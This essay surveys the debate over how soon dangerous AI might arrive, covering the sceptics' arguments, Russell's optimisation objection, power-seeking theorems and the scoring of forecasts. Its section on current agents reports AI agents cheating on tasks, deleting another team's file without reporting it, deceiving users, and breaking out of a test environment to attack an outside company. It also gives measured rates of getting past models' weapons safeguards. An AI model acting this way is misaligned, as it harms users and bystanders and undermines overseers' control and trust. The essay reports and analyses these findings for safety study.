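# Timescales of AI Risk: Long-Range Speculation, Near-Term Forecasts and Present Priorities

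## The argument and where it came from

Since about 2014, researchers and commentators have argued over how far ahead it makes sense to worry about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). One camp thinks that machines able to threaten humanity could arrive within decades, and wants work on controlling them to start now. Sceptics answer that such machines are at least fifty or a hundred years away. They don't object to speculation about them, but think it should not decide what governments, laboratories and the public attend to today. The sceptical position took shape between 2014 and 2016 in interviews, short essays and conference panels rather than in a founding text, mostly as a reply to warnings from famous people outside the field.

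Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, though forecasters define it differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### The warnings

The idea behind the warnings goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Fifty years later Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, objected to Good's argument that some problems resist any amount of cleverness. His essay is excerpted in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, published by the Machine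 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI. By then the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had brought the idea to a general readership with *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that people would have to solve the problem of controlling such a machine before they built one.

The physicist Stephen Hawking warned that "development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said he did not understand "why some people aren't concerned". Fortune's *Forget the naysayers* (2015) quoted both. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) asked working researchers to comment on Musk's phrase.

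*The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015) listed the funding that followed that year: $10 million from Musk for safety research, through a young non-profit called the Future of Life Institute; $15 million for a new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence; and $1 billion for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory.

Several researchers whom the press presented as sceptics had signed an open letter calling for safety research. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) had nearly 7,000 signatures when *AI Magazine* printed it, and early signatories included Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Oren Etzioni alongside Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. The signatories agreed that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The text never mentions superintelligence and gives no timescales, which probably made it easier to sign.

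### The replies from AI researchers

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote the bluntest reply. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, which Robohub ran on 11 November 2014, he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people had seen computers learn to label pictures and had mistaken that one skill for intelligence in general. A Roomba can find its way round a rearranged living room and circle over a dirty patch until it no longer detects grit in its suction system, but it cannot tell a person from any other obstacle and has no concept of a house. Malevolence would take far more, including an intention to harm and an understanding of people. Brooks expected each of these to require harder inventions than landing a winged machine on a branch, which engineers had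 only recently managed after more than a century of flight. He thought that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard in thirty years.

Brooks drew on a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, all made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and predictions tended strongly to put the event fifteen to twenty-five years after the year they were made. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. This is awkward for his own essay, because "most likely, centuries" is also a guess, and a few lines later he calls the time scale "a completely open question". He also dismissed speculation, calling worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering" and a waste of time.

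Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the argument its lasting image. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded and polluted in hundreds of years, and people might be dying there, but it is "just not productive to work on that right now". Evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, he said, so far off "that I don't know how to productively work on that".

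Ng claimed that the danger is very distant and that nobody can usefully prepare for it. He had some evidence for the first claim. Translation programs had been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it, so people must learn very differently. His only support for the second claim was that he did not know where to start, but somebody else might.

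Ng also thought the worry did damage. In *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks* (Garling, 2015), he called the "evil killer robots" talk "an unnecessary distraction" from technology's effect on jobs, such as those of 3.5 million American truck drivers. He went further in a Quora answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, saying that such fears were already leading policy makers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", though he did not name a policy or a sum.

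The two sides met on 10 December 2015 at *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), a symposium at the year's main machine learning conference, in Montreal. Ng changed his overpopulation example from Mars to Alpha Centauri. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, reports Ng's main argument as being that even superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, cannot predict anything five years ahead, so longer-range predictions are useless. Krakovna helped to organise the symposium, so Ng very probably made this argument, but his exact wording is uncertain because Krakovna was paraphrasing and Conn's account of the event omits the remark.

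Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, set the same limit. In March 2016, the Maclean's article *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ* quoted his answer when asked when machines would reach human-level abilities. "More than five years," Hinton said, and he would go no further "because I don't think we can see much beyond five years". AlphaGo's win showed that shorter forecasts can fail too, since the common view two years earlier had been that a computer would need at least another decade to win at Go.

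Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, answered Ng on the spot. Krakovna reports him saying that if nobody knows anything about the world more than five years out, then nobody can rule out general AI in twenty. *The Future of AI* (Tegmark, 2016) reports that at a meeting in New York a month later, Shanahan named two common mistakes: thinking that human-level AI is a couple of years away, and thinking it so distant "that we don't need to think about it very much".

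Ng said he lacked a list of things to work on, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, supplied one. It included keeping a system's goals stable, making sure people can interrupt it, and containing it during testing. Legg called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". According to Conn's report, Ng told the audience he was glad others were studying the ethical side of AI but did not want to spend his own time on it.

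Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, is harder to classify. In February 2014 he told Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, that machines would eventually rival humans in intelligence, but he did not believe in the "singularity", the idea that self-improving machines will cause limitless runaway progress. He argued that growth that feels exponential may be the early part of an S-shaped curve, and that researchers who expect easy progress may be heading towards an obstacle they cannot see. A year later he described the singularity as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it".

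LeCun sounds like Ng here, but he took a different position from Ng's when somebody asked him to clarify. Even if an AI uprising is very unlikely and very far in the future, he wrote, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". His model was the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which began work before genetic engineering was in wide use. He added that there was quite a bit of time. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted the reply in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published on Slate Star Codex in May 2015. A commenter in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI) summarized a video of LeCun as saying that people should talk about the danger but not act on it. LeCun's written reply, in which he calls for precautions, is better evidence of his view than the commenter's summary.

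Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, took much the same line in January 2016. He told Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that people were "grossly overestimating the progress" and that machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and only in very specialised ways. He still thought it important to consider the eventual consequences ("We ought to be talking about these things"), but in the foreseeable future he worried more about misuse: military applications, manipulative advertising, and the social effects of lost jobs. As late as February 2022, he wrote in CTV News' *Could AI one day be smarter than the human brain?* (2022) that there was no scientific basis for predicting when superintelligence would come. He has since changed his mind about the urgency, and *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez,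 2026) reports him warning of that outcome within ten years.

Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main association of AI researchers, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft made a careful case for the middle ground in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, published in October 2015. They said that computer scientists must keep investigating how people might lose control of machines, even if the risks are "very small and far in the future". They considered near-term problems more important, such as software bugs, cyberattacks and the effects of automation on wages. One problem on their list belongs to both periods. A self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 miles an hour. They remarked that many stories of runaway superintelligence are variations on this failure to say what one means. If that is right, some work on the distant danger can start with today's machines.

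### Five premises

None of these people set the sceptical argument out in steps. The five-premise form is a reconstruction from their scattered remarks:

1. Near-term forecasts are more reliable than long-range ones.
2. Talk about AI in the distant future is speculation, that is, reasoning about what could happen without a date or probability that anyone could score. It is legitimate as such.
3. Malevolent AI, if it comes, is fifty to a hundred years away or more.
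4. Little useful can be done about it yet.
5. Attention to it distorts priorities and public understanding.

The conclusion is that malevolent AI should not set present priorities. Ng comes closest to holding the whole set.

| | 1. Near-term forecasts better | 2. Speculation legitimate | 3. Fifty years off or more | 4. Little useful to do yet | 5. Attention distorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2014 | In part: long-range dates are guesses | No | Yes: centuries | Yes | Yes |
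| Ng, 2015–16 | Yes, by Krakovna's paraphrase | Yes, if others do it | Yes: hundreds of years or more | Yes | Yes |
| LeCun, 2014–15 | In part: research is driving in fog | Yes | Very far off, no figure | No | In part: hype hurts AI research |
| Bengio, 2016 | Not stated until 2022 | Yes | Not close, no figure | Not stated | Not stated, but misuse worried him more |
| Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015 | Not stated | Yes | Willing to assume it is far off | No | Not stated, but near-term risks first |

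Brooks and Ng are the only ones in the table who gave even a rough number for premise 3, and both said centuries. "Fifty to a hundred years or more" is therefore a milder claim than theirs and easier to defend. Even so, it was not a consensus view. Slate Star Codex cites a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which AI researchers on average gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, though people who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to reply. The claim also depends partly on the word "malevolent", since a danger that needs no evil intent could arrive sooner. In November 2016, Dafoe and Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the risk need not come from malevolence.

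Premises 1 and 3 are hard to reconcile. "Not for a hundred years" is a long-range forecast, and someone who thinks such forecasts are worthless can't consistently rely on one. Shanahan's reply to Ng made this point briefly. A sceptic can say instead that nobody knows the date, but the argument then loses its reason for calm and has to rest on premise 4.

The participants divided mainly over premise 4. Alexander thought that sceptics and believers hardly disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive, but did disagree about "when we should start preparing". He overstated the agreement on dates, since Ng's estimate of centuries is far from the survey's 2040. But he was right that the date alone did not settle when to prepare, because LeCun, Dietterich and Horvitz all treated the danger as remote and still wanted people working on it.

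The sceptics also meant different things by distortion, and a sceptic could accept any one of their complaints and reject the others. Ng was thinking of workers about to lose their jobs. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, who wanted attention on automated traders that could crash the economy and power grids that could overreact to fluctuations. LeCun feared for the field itself, having written in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades".

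The conclusion reached official US policy in October 2016, when the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It allowed that "prudence dictates some attention" to the harmful possibilities, in a passage that Robotics Law Journal (2016) reprinted. But it said that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", as quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

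## What "malevolent AI" means and why the meaning changes the date

The phrase "malevolent AI" covers four different things, so people who say it is at least fifty years away may be right about one danger and wrong about another.

Malevolent AI, in the strict sense, is AI that intends to harm people. The only examples come from fiction. Brooks's Robohub essay lists *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot*, films in which a computer decides it cannot trust people to run things and starts killing them.

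Many writers use the phrase more loosely, for an AI that harms people while pursuing some other goal, without any malice towards them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because running trials on everybody at once is the fastest way to test its millions of candidate drugs. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) quotes the story in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* before disputing what it proves. Real cases are smaller, such as the one in 2012 when faulty code in the trading algorithms of the firm Knight Capital made millions of trading decisions in forty-five minutes and lost the firm $440 million. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a 2015 reply to two sceptics, uses the episode as an example of harm without malice,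 because the algorithms were efficient at something their programmers had not intended.

A person can also use an AI to do harm, in which case the malice is human. The philosopher John Searle, the other sceptic in MIRI's title, found it easy to imagine robots that somebody had programmed to kill everyone in sight. Helping people make weapons is a more pressing concern. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, measures how often an attacker can get past a model's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, though an attacker who does so is still far from having a weapon. A single attempt worked on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

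Finally, harm can build up from many ordinary systems, none of which does much damage alone. Gray Swan also tests for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, and for "dark patterns", which steer users against their own interests. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on the sycophancy test and 30.7% on the dark patterns test. Flattery that hardly matters in one answer might matter a good deal when repeated over millions of conversations, though a test of one model cannot measure the total harm.

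Misuse and accumulated harm require no new invention, so the claim that they are "fifty years away" is wrong. The disagreement over dates is about deliberate malice and indifference.

### How Brooks got to centuries

Brooks was writing about deliberate malice. He pointed out that a 2014 program could label a picture of a cat without knowing that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It had no wants, and it couldn't explain how it knew what it knew or work out what would follow if its knowledge were false. A malevolent machine would need all of these abilities. It would also need an intention to harm, a grasp of human motives, a direct understanding of the world, and hands or other tools good enough to outmanoeuvre people.

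He then argued that faster computers would not supply what was missing. Researchers had known for decades about the symbol grounding problem, the difficulty of connecting the symbols inside a machine to the things they stand for, but had made little progress on it. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years writing out common sense as millions of logical sentences, yet no AI system had gained even a simple understanding of the world from them. Baxter, a factory robot from Brooks's own company, would stop and back off when it bumped into someone, but its software did not connect that person with the one who had trained it. Brooks would not believe that a human brain could be simulated within fifty years until he saw a simulated worm's brain produce all of a worm's behaviour. He expected each requirement to take hard discoveries of its own, which is why his estimate ran to centuries.

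The last step is weak because one method might meet several of the requirements, so they need not be separate projects, each with its own long wait. This has largely happened with understanding. Thorstad, who is sceptical of AI catastrophe, cites research finding that language models show a consistently high degree of moral understanding. The models acquired it by training on vast amounts of text, without anyone first having to program common sense by hand.

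### Danger without malice

MIRI objected that Brooks and Searle had answered a worry that Bostrom did not have. Searle argued that malice requires real motives, that real motives require consciousness, and that computers have none. MIRI replied with Searle's own example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov without being conscious. Bostrom was worried about a machine that would be as good at rearranging the physical world as Deep Blue was at rearranging chess pieces. Such a machine would be just as dangerous to the people in its way if it felt nothing, just as an invasive species can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them.

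LeCun received the same reply a year later. In a Facebook post that he marked as not quite serious, he wrote that a takeover would need a general AI "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable", and proposed building a specialised AI to destroy it. Muehlhauser (2016), a former head of MIRI, answered in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent AI, but he agreed with LeCun that any danger was probably decades off. Dafoe and Russell placed the danger in deploying "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives". They traced this problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who described it in 1960.

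Russell makes the point mathematically in a passage that both MIRI and Muehlhauser quote. If a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. Suppose a controller divides 100 units of water between a factory and a town, and its objective counts only the factory's output. If every unit of water raises output, the best plan gives the factory 100 and the town nothing. The town loses its water because the objective leaves it out and because it competes with the factory for water. The objective gives an optimiser no reason to disturb a quantity that neither helps nor hinders its goal.

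This answers only part of Brooks's case. An indifferent machine needs no intention to harm, but it would still need to understand the world and outmanoeuvre anyone who tried to stop it before it could threaten humanity as a whole. MIRI also assumes that a machine with a mistake in its goal would still be able to function. Knight Capital is poor evidence for that, since the faulty code mainly hurt the firm that ran it, and the episode was over within an hour.

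The reply changes which evidence bears on the date. Slow progress on feelings, consciousness or spite is no longer a reason for calm, because the question becomes when machines will be capable enough. The reply doesn't imply that this date is early. MIRI allowed that people anticipating such machines in 2015 might be as early as someone anticipating the Wright brothers in 1750, and Bostrom thought the experts in his own survey had given too little weight to late arrival. But capability can also arrive sooner than expected, as Bengio has come to think.

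### Would a capable machine seek power?

A wrong goal leads to catastrophe only if the machine pursues it at humanity's expense. The usual reason for expecting this is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, will help an agent achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents, including those with harmless-sounding goals, would pursue these things.

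Thorstad argues that the inference treats claims of very different strength as if they were the same. Power may be useful for most goals, but it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires the strongest claim, that agents will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but an agent could pursue some power without pursuing that much.

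The best-known attempt at a proof is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define the power an agent has in a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the formula subtracts so that only future rewards count. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power is then roughly the agent's ability to get whatever it turns out to want. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, a state that opens up more possible futures has at least as much power as one that opens up fewer.

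For example, suppose a machine can either shut down and remain in that state forever, or stay on and settle in any of four other states. If we assign five different rewards to the five states at random, shutdown has a one-in-five chance of getting the highest reward. A machine that seeks the highest reward will therefore stay on in four cases out of five.

Thorstad's three objections seriously weaken the theorem as an argument for catastrophe. Resisting shutdown is different from wanting to rule. A machine whose goal is to save the whales would also gain "power" in the theorem's sense by staying on. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering people might reduce a machine's options by leaving it fewer agents to deal with.

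The result also depends on how one counts states. Thorstad proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the machine can move around in but never leave. With twenty such states in the small example, the same reasoning predicts that the machine will enter Dreamland in twenty of twenty-four cases. If this prediction is right, engineers have an easy fix. But if a clever machine would recognize that Dreamland amounts to being switched off, counting states is a poor way to predict its behavior.

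Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can learn little about a trained machine by shuffling its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but his upbringing was never likely to swap them. In the same way, the relevant facts about an AI system are how its developers trained it and what it learned.

Thorstad is less convincing on the cancer story. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a modern model would not misread the request as crudely as Russell's machine does, but weak evidence about how it would act, because a system can describe the right action and take another. Thorstad also asks for proof that "a wide range" of agents would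 seek catastrophic power, but the version of the argument he sets out, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, requires only that some do. Someone who doubts that the tendency is general still has to explain why no single powerful system would have it.

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016), also a philosopher, gives another reason for calm. He grants that an AI could destroy us without malice, just as people who spray ants on a kitchen bench probably don't hate them. He also grants that a superintelligence bent on our extinction would be very hard to stop, but he denies that AI research is likely to produce one. He argues that machines will gain the ability to plan and act in the world gradually, and that this gradual arrival gives people "ample protection". Part of his prediction has come true, because AI agents that carry out long tasks are now in ordinary use but are still far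 from all-powerful. They provide a modest test of whether people can catch and correct wrong goals as AI becomes more capable.

### What current agents do

Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. The US standards agency NIST warns that a model may settle on an unintended solution that earns a high reward, which is called reward hacking. Gray Swan tested 20 models for it in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the firm counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached a goal in a way that undermined that goal, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting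 it.

The cheating rates Gray Swan published in December 2026 vary widely. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Chinese news report on the results, Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
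| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The deleted file is a small-scale example of Russell's missing variable. The agent's goal was to free up space, and the other team's work competed with that goal, so the case is relevant to indifference. Showing malice would require an agent that did damage even when doing so didn't help with its task, and Gray Swan's test doesn't cover that.

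An AI agent that deceives its users is not necessarily malevolent. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the independent evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. Concealing a shortcut shows a worrying kind of intention, but a student who cheats and lies about it is not usually trying to hurt the teacher. METR collected these cases because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

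Most of the damage so far is slight. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 user complaints and rates about 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, though nobody has verified the complaints and a language model sorted them. Eastmoney reports a more serious incident in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company. Such incidents fall far short of the permanent loss of human control that Thorstad wants evidence for.

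*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found attempts to cheat in every model it examined for the behaviour. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The institute uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive, but the findings do count against Thorstad's reliance on a model's good answers.

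AISI also found no clear link between capability and how often models cheat, and concluded that the behaviour depends largely on training methods. The date of dangerous AI therefore depends on how often training produces systems with wrong goals, as well as on how much damage their capability would let them do. Gray Swan's lowest scores suggest that developers can make cheating rare, which supports Agar's view. But AISI warns that removing it reliably may not be easy, given that researchers had reported it in leading models more than a year earlier.

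## Forecasts, scenarios and speculation: what each can be held to

Although "fifty years away" sounds like a forecast, nobody could judge it right or wrong as stated. Whether that is a fault depends on the speaker's purpose.

A forecast is a claim about the future with a date, a stated probability and a way to tell whether it came true. For example, someone might give a 70% chance that every model in Gray Swan's public tracker will have a cheating rate below 5% on 31 December 2027. Anyone could check the tracker that day to see whether the claim came true.

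A scenario is a worked-out story of how events could unfold. Its author uses it to explore consequences and need not think it the most likely outcome. Russell's story of the cancer cure is a scenario, and it would be useful as a warning even if no one ever built such a machine.

Speculation, as defined earlier, has no date or probability to score. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) mentions people who think that "we could one day lose control of AI systems" through the rise of superintelligences that don't act as we wish. Because "one day" sets no deadline, a year in which this doesn't happen can't refute the claim.

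Brooks and Ng were not forecasting in this sense either. "Hundreds of years" is a rough date without a probability, and neither of them said what would count as the arrival of malevolent AI. The 2014 survey in which researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 is closer to a forecast, though people may well disagree in 2040 about what "human-level" meant.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

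Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better. Suppose Ana gives the Gray Swan question 70% and Ben gives it 20%. If every model comes in under 5%, Ana scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and Ben scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If any model comes in at 5% or higher, Ana scores 0.49 and Ben scores 0.04. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Squaring the gap rewards honesty. Suppose Ana believes 70% but is tempted to say 100% to look decisive. If the score were just the size of the gap, she would expect 0.42 for the honest answer and 0.30 for the exaggeration, so exaggerating would give her the better (lower) score. With squared gaps, she expects 0.21 for the honest answer and 0.30 for the exaggeration. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* and says *p* expects a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper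 scoring rule.

One question is very weak evidence, since Ben may have been unlucky. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third forecaster, Cleo, answer ten more questions, and five of the ten events happen.

| | Said of the five events that happened | Said of the five that didn't | Calibration error | Discrimination | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% each time | 50% each time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
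| Ben | 80% four times, 20% once | 20% four times, 80% once | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Cleo | 30% each time | 10% each time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Ana's is perfect, because half of the events she put at 50% happened, but her forecasts are no more informative than a coin toss. Ben's is also perfect, because four of the five events he put at 80% happened, and one of the five he put at 20%. Ben also has some discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Cleo discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. She never gave any event more than 30%, but anyone who noticed the pattern in her numbers could use them to pick out every event that would happen.

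The columns fit together exactly. To get the calibration error, take each probability a forecaster used, find the share of those events that happened, square the gap between the two, and average over all the forecasts. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those shares and the overall share of events that happened, *b*, which is a half here. Then

average Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + *b*(1 − *b*)

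For Ben this gives 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. The last term depends only on the questions, so two people who answered different questions can't directly compare their scores.

### Why nobody can mark most old long-range claims

Muehlhauser ran into these requirements in a 2019 review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which examined how forecasts made ten or more years ahead had turned out. He complained that most arguments were anecdotal, with one side listing old predictions that look prescient and the other listing failures. He looked for systematic studies, considered scoring some old forecasts himself, and commissioned a new study from researchers whose earlier work he found transparent. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of this work.

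Some of the forecasts in that commissioned study are easy to check. One from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000. The measured concentration that year was about 370, so the forecast was wrong, though not by much. A 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to check. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests and at nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. If chess is enough, Deep Blue had made the prediction true by 1997, but if the machine had to be generally intelligent, the prediction was false. More data would not settle this because the disagreement is over what the words mean, as it often is with "malevolent AI".

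Precise wording doesn't guarantee that the data needed to check a forecast will exist. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers checking it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. The Gray Swan question would have the same problem if the firm stopped publishing its table.

Even the carbon dioxide forecast has no Brier score, because its author gave no probability. Few of the forecasters Muehlhauser looked at said how confident they were, and those who did used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which mean very different things to different readers. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each one, but overconfident if they were 90% sure.

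A good score also means little without a baseline, a cruder method to compare it with. Anyone can score well by predicting that the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in his long study of political experts by fixing the possible answers in advance. He could then compare the experts with a "dart-throwing chimp", which would be right half the time on a question with two answers and a third of the time on a question with three. Muehlhauser rarely found long-range studies that allowed such a comparison. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in the most prominent ones had ever checked the results, and some studies whose organisers did plan a check had not used a proper scoring rule.

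Appointing a judge can sometimes make a vague claim testable. The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether certain "low-energy nuclear reaction" devices would prove effective before 2019, and took that to mean "fairly convincing evidence" that they produced excess heat. Two named people were to decide whether the evidence was convincing, and a panel of three physicists would settle any disagreement. Forecasts of human-level AI could be judged the same way, but forecasters would then have to predict the judges' opinions as well as what the machines can do. Muehlhauser also warns that the method can be prohibitively expensive.

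The review gives less support than one might expect to the first sceptical premise, that near-term forecasts are more reliable. Muehlhauser found that hardly anyone had kept the records needed to tell whether long-range forecasts are accurate, although Tetlock and colleagues have since published results for some of their own long-range questions. Until somebody scores such forecasts, any claim that their record is good or terrible is anecdotal.

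### Near and far in four senses

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are vague in a different way. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers on AI ethics had used them to mix four measures: how advanced the AI systems are, when the effects on society arrive, how certain and well understood those effects are, and how much is at stake. Even a single author could switch between measures. Miles Brundage, in a guide to careers in AI policy, called an issue near-term if society is "grappling with" it today, and long-term if it arises only, or much more, when AI is far more advanced. Because he defined the first label by time and the second by capability, a problem that today's software will cause in 2060 fits neither definition.

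Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would overlook such problems, and they asked how injustices from current algorithms might affect inequality for a very long time. Suppose a bank's software wrongly turns down loan applicants from poor districts. The software is ordinary and the refusals are happening now, so by those measures the issue is near. But families who can't buy a house have less to leave to their children, and the gap may last for generations after the bank has replaced the software. Researchers can count this year's refusals, but a claim about how they will affect the distribution of wealth by 2070 is about as speculative as most claims about superintelligence.

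People who use the labels loosely can mistake what they disagree about. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued that superintelligence was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom had never based his argument on its coming soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the work was and whether anyone could usefully do it yet, which is again the fourth premise.

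The sceptical argument can lead to a similar mistake. Its first premise is about horizons, the time between a claim and the date it concerns, but its conclusion is about which problems deserve attention. Trusting only short-range forecasts doesn't automatically give someone a reason to favour present harms, because the case for working on a present harm often rests on a prediction of where it will lead. For example, most of Ng's 3.5 million truck drivers still had their jobs in 2015. He was worried about what would happen to them later, and he gave no date.

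Prunkl and Whittlestone admit that the four measures are not independent, since studying the largest effects may mean accepting more speculative questions. They treat certainty and stakes as reasons for choosing a topic, not as ways in which it can be near-term. On that reading, Ng's remark about Mars is mainly about certainty, and his doubt that anyone could usefully prepare would remain even if the date turned out to be close.

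### Judging speculation that nobody can score

Speculation has no Brier score, so critics need another standard for judging it. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann proposed one in a debate about emerging technologies in general, with nanotechnology and human enhancement as his main targets. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) objects to what he called "foreshortening the conditional", in which a writer begins with "if" and a remote possibility, then moves to "then" and a consequence that demands immediate attention. By the end of the sentence, the writer is treating the possibility as a coming fact.

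His clearest example is about ageing. It is legitimate to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Some enthusiasts go on to claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however remote its success may be.

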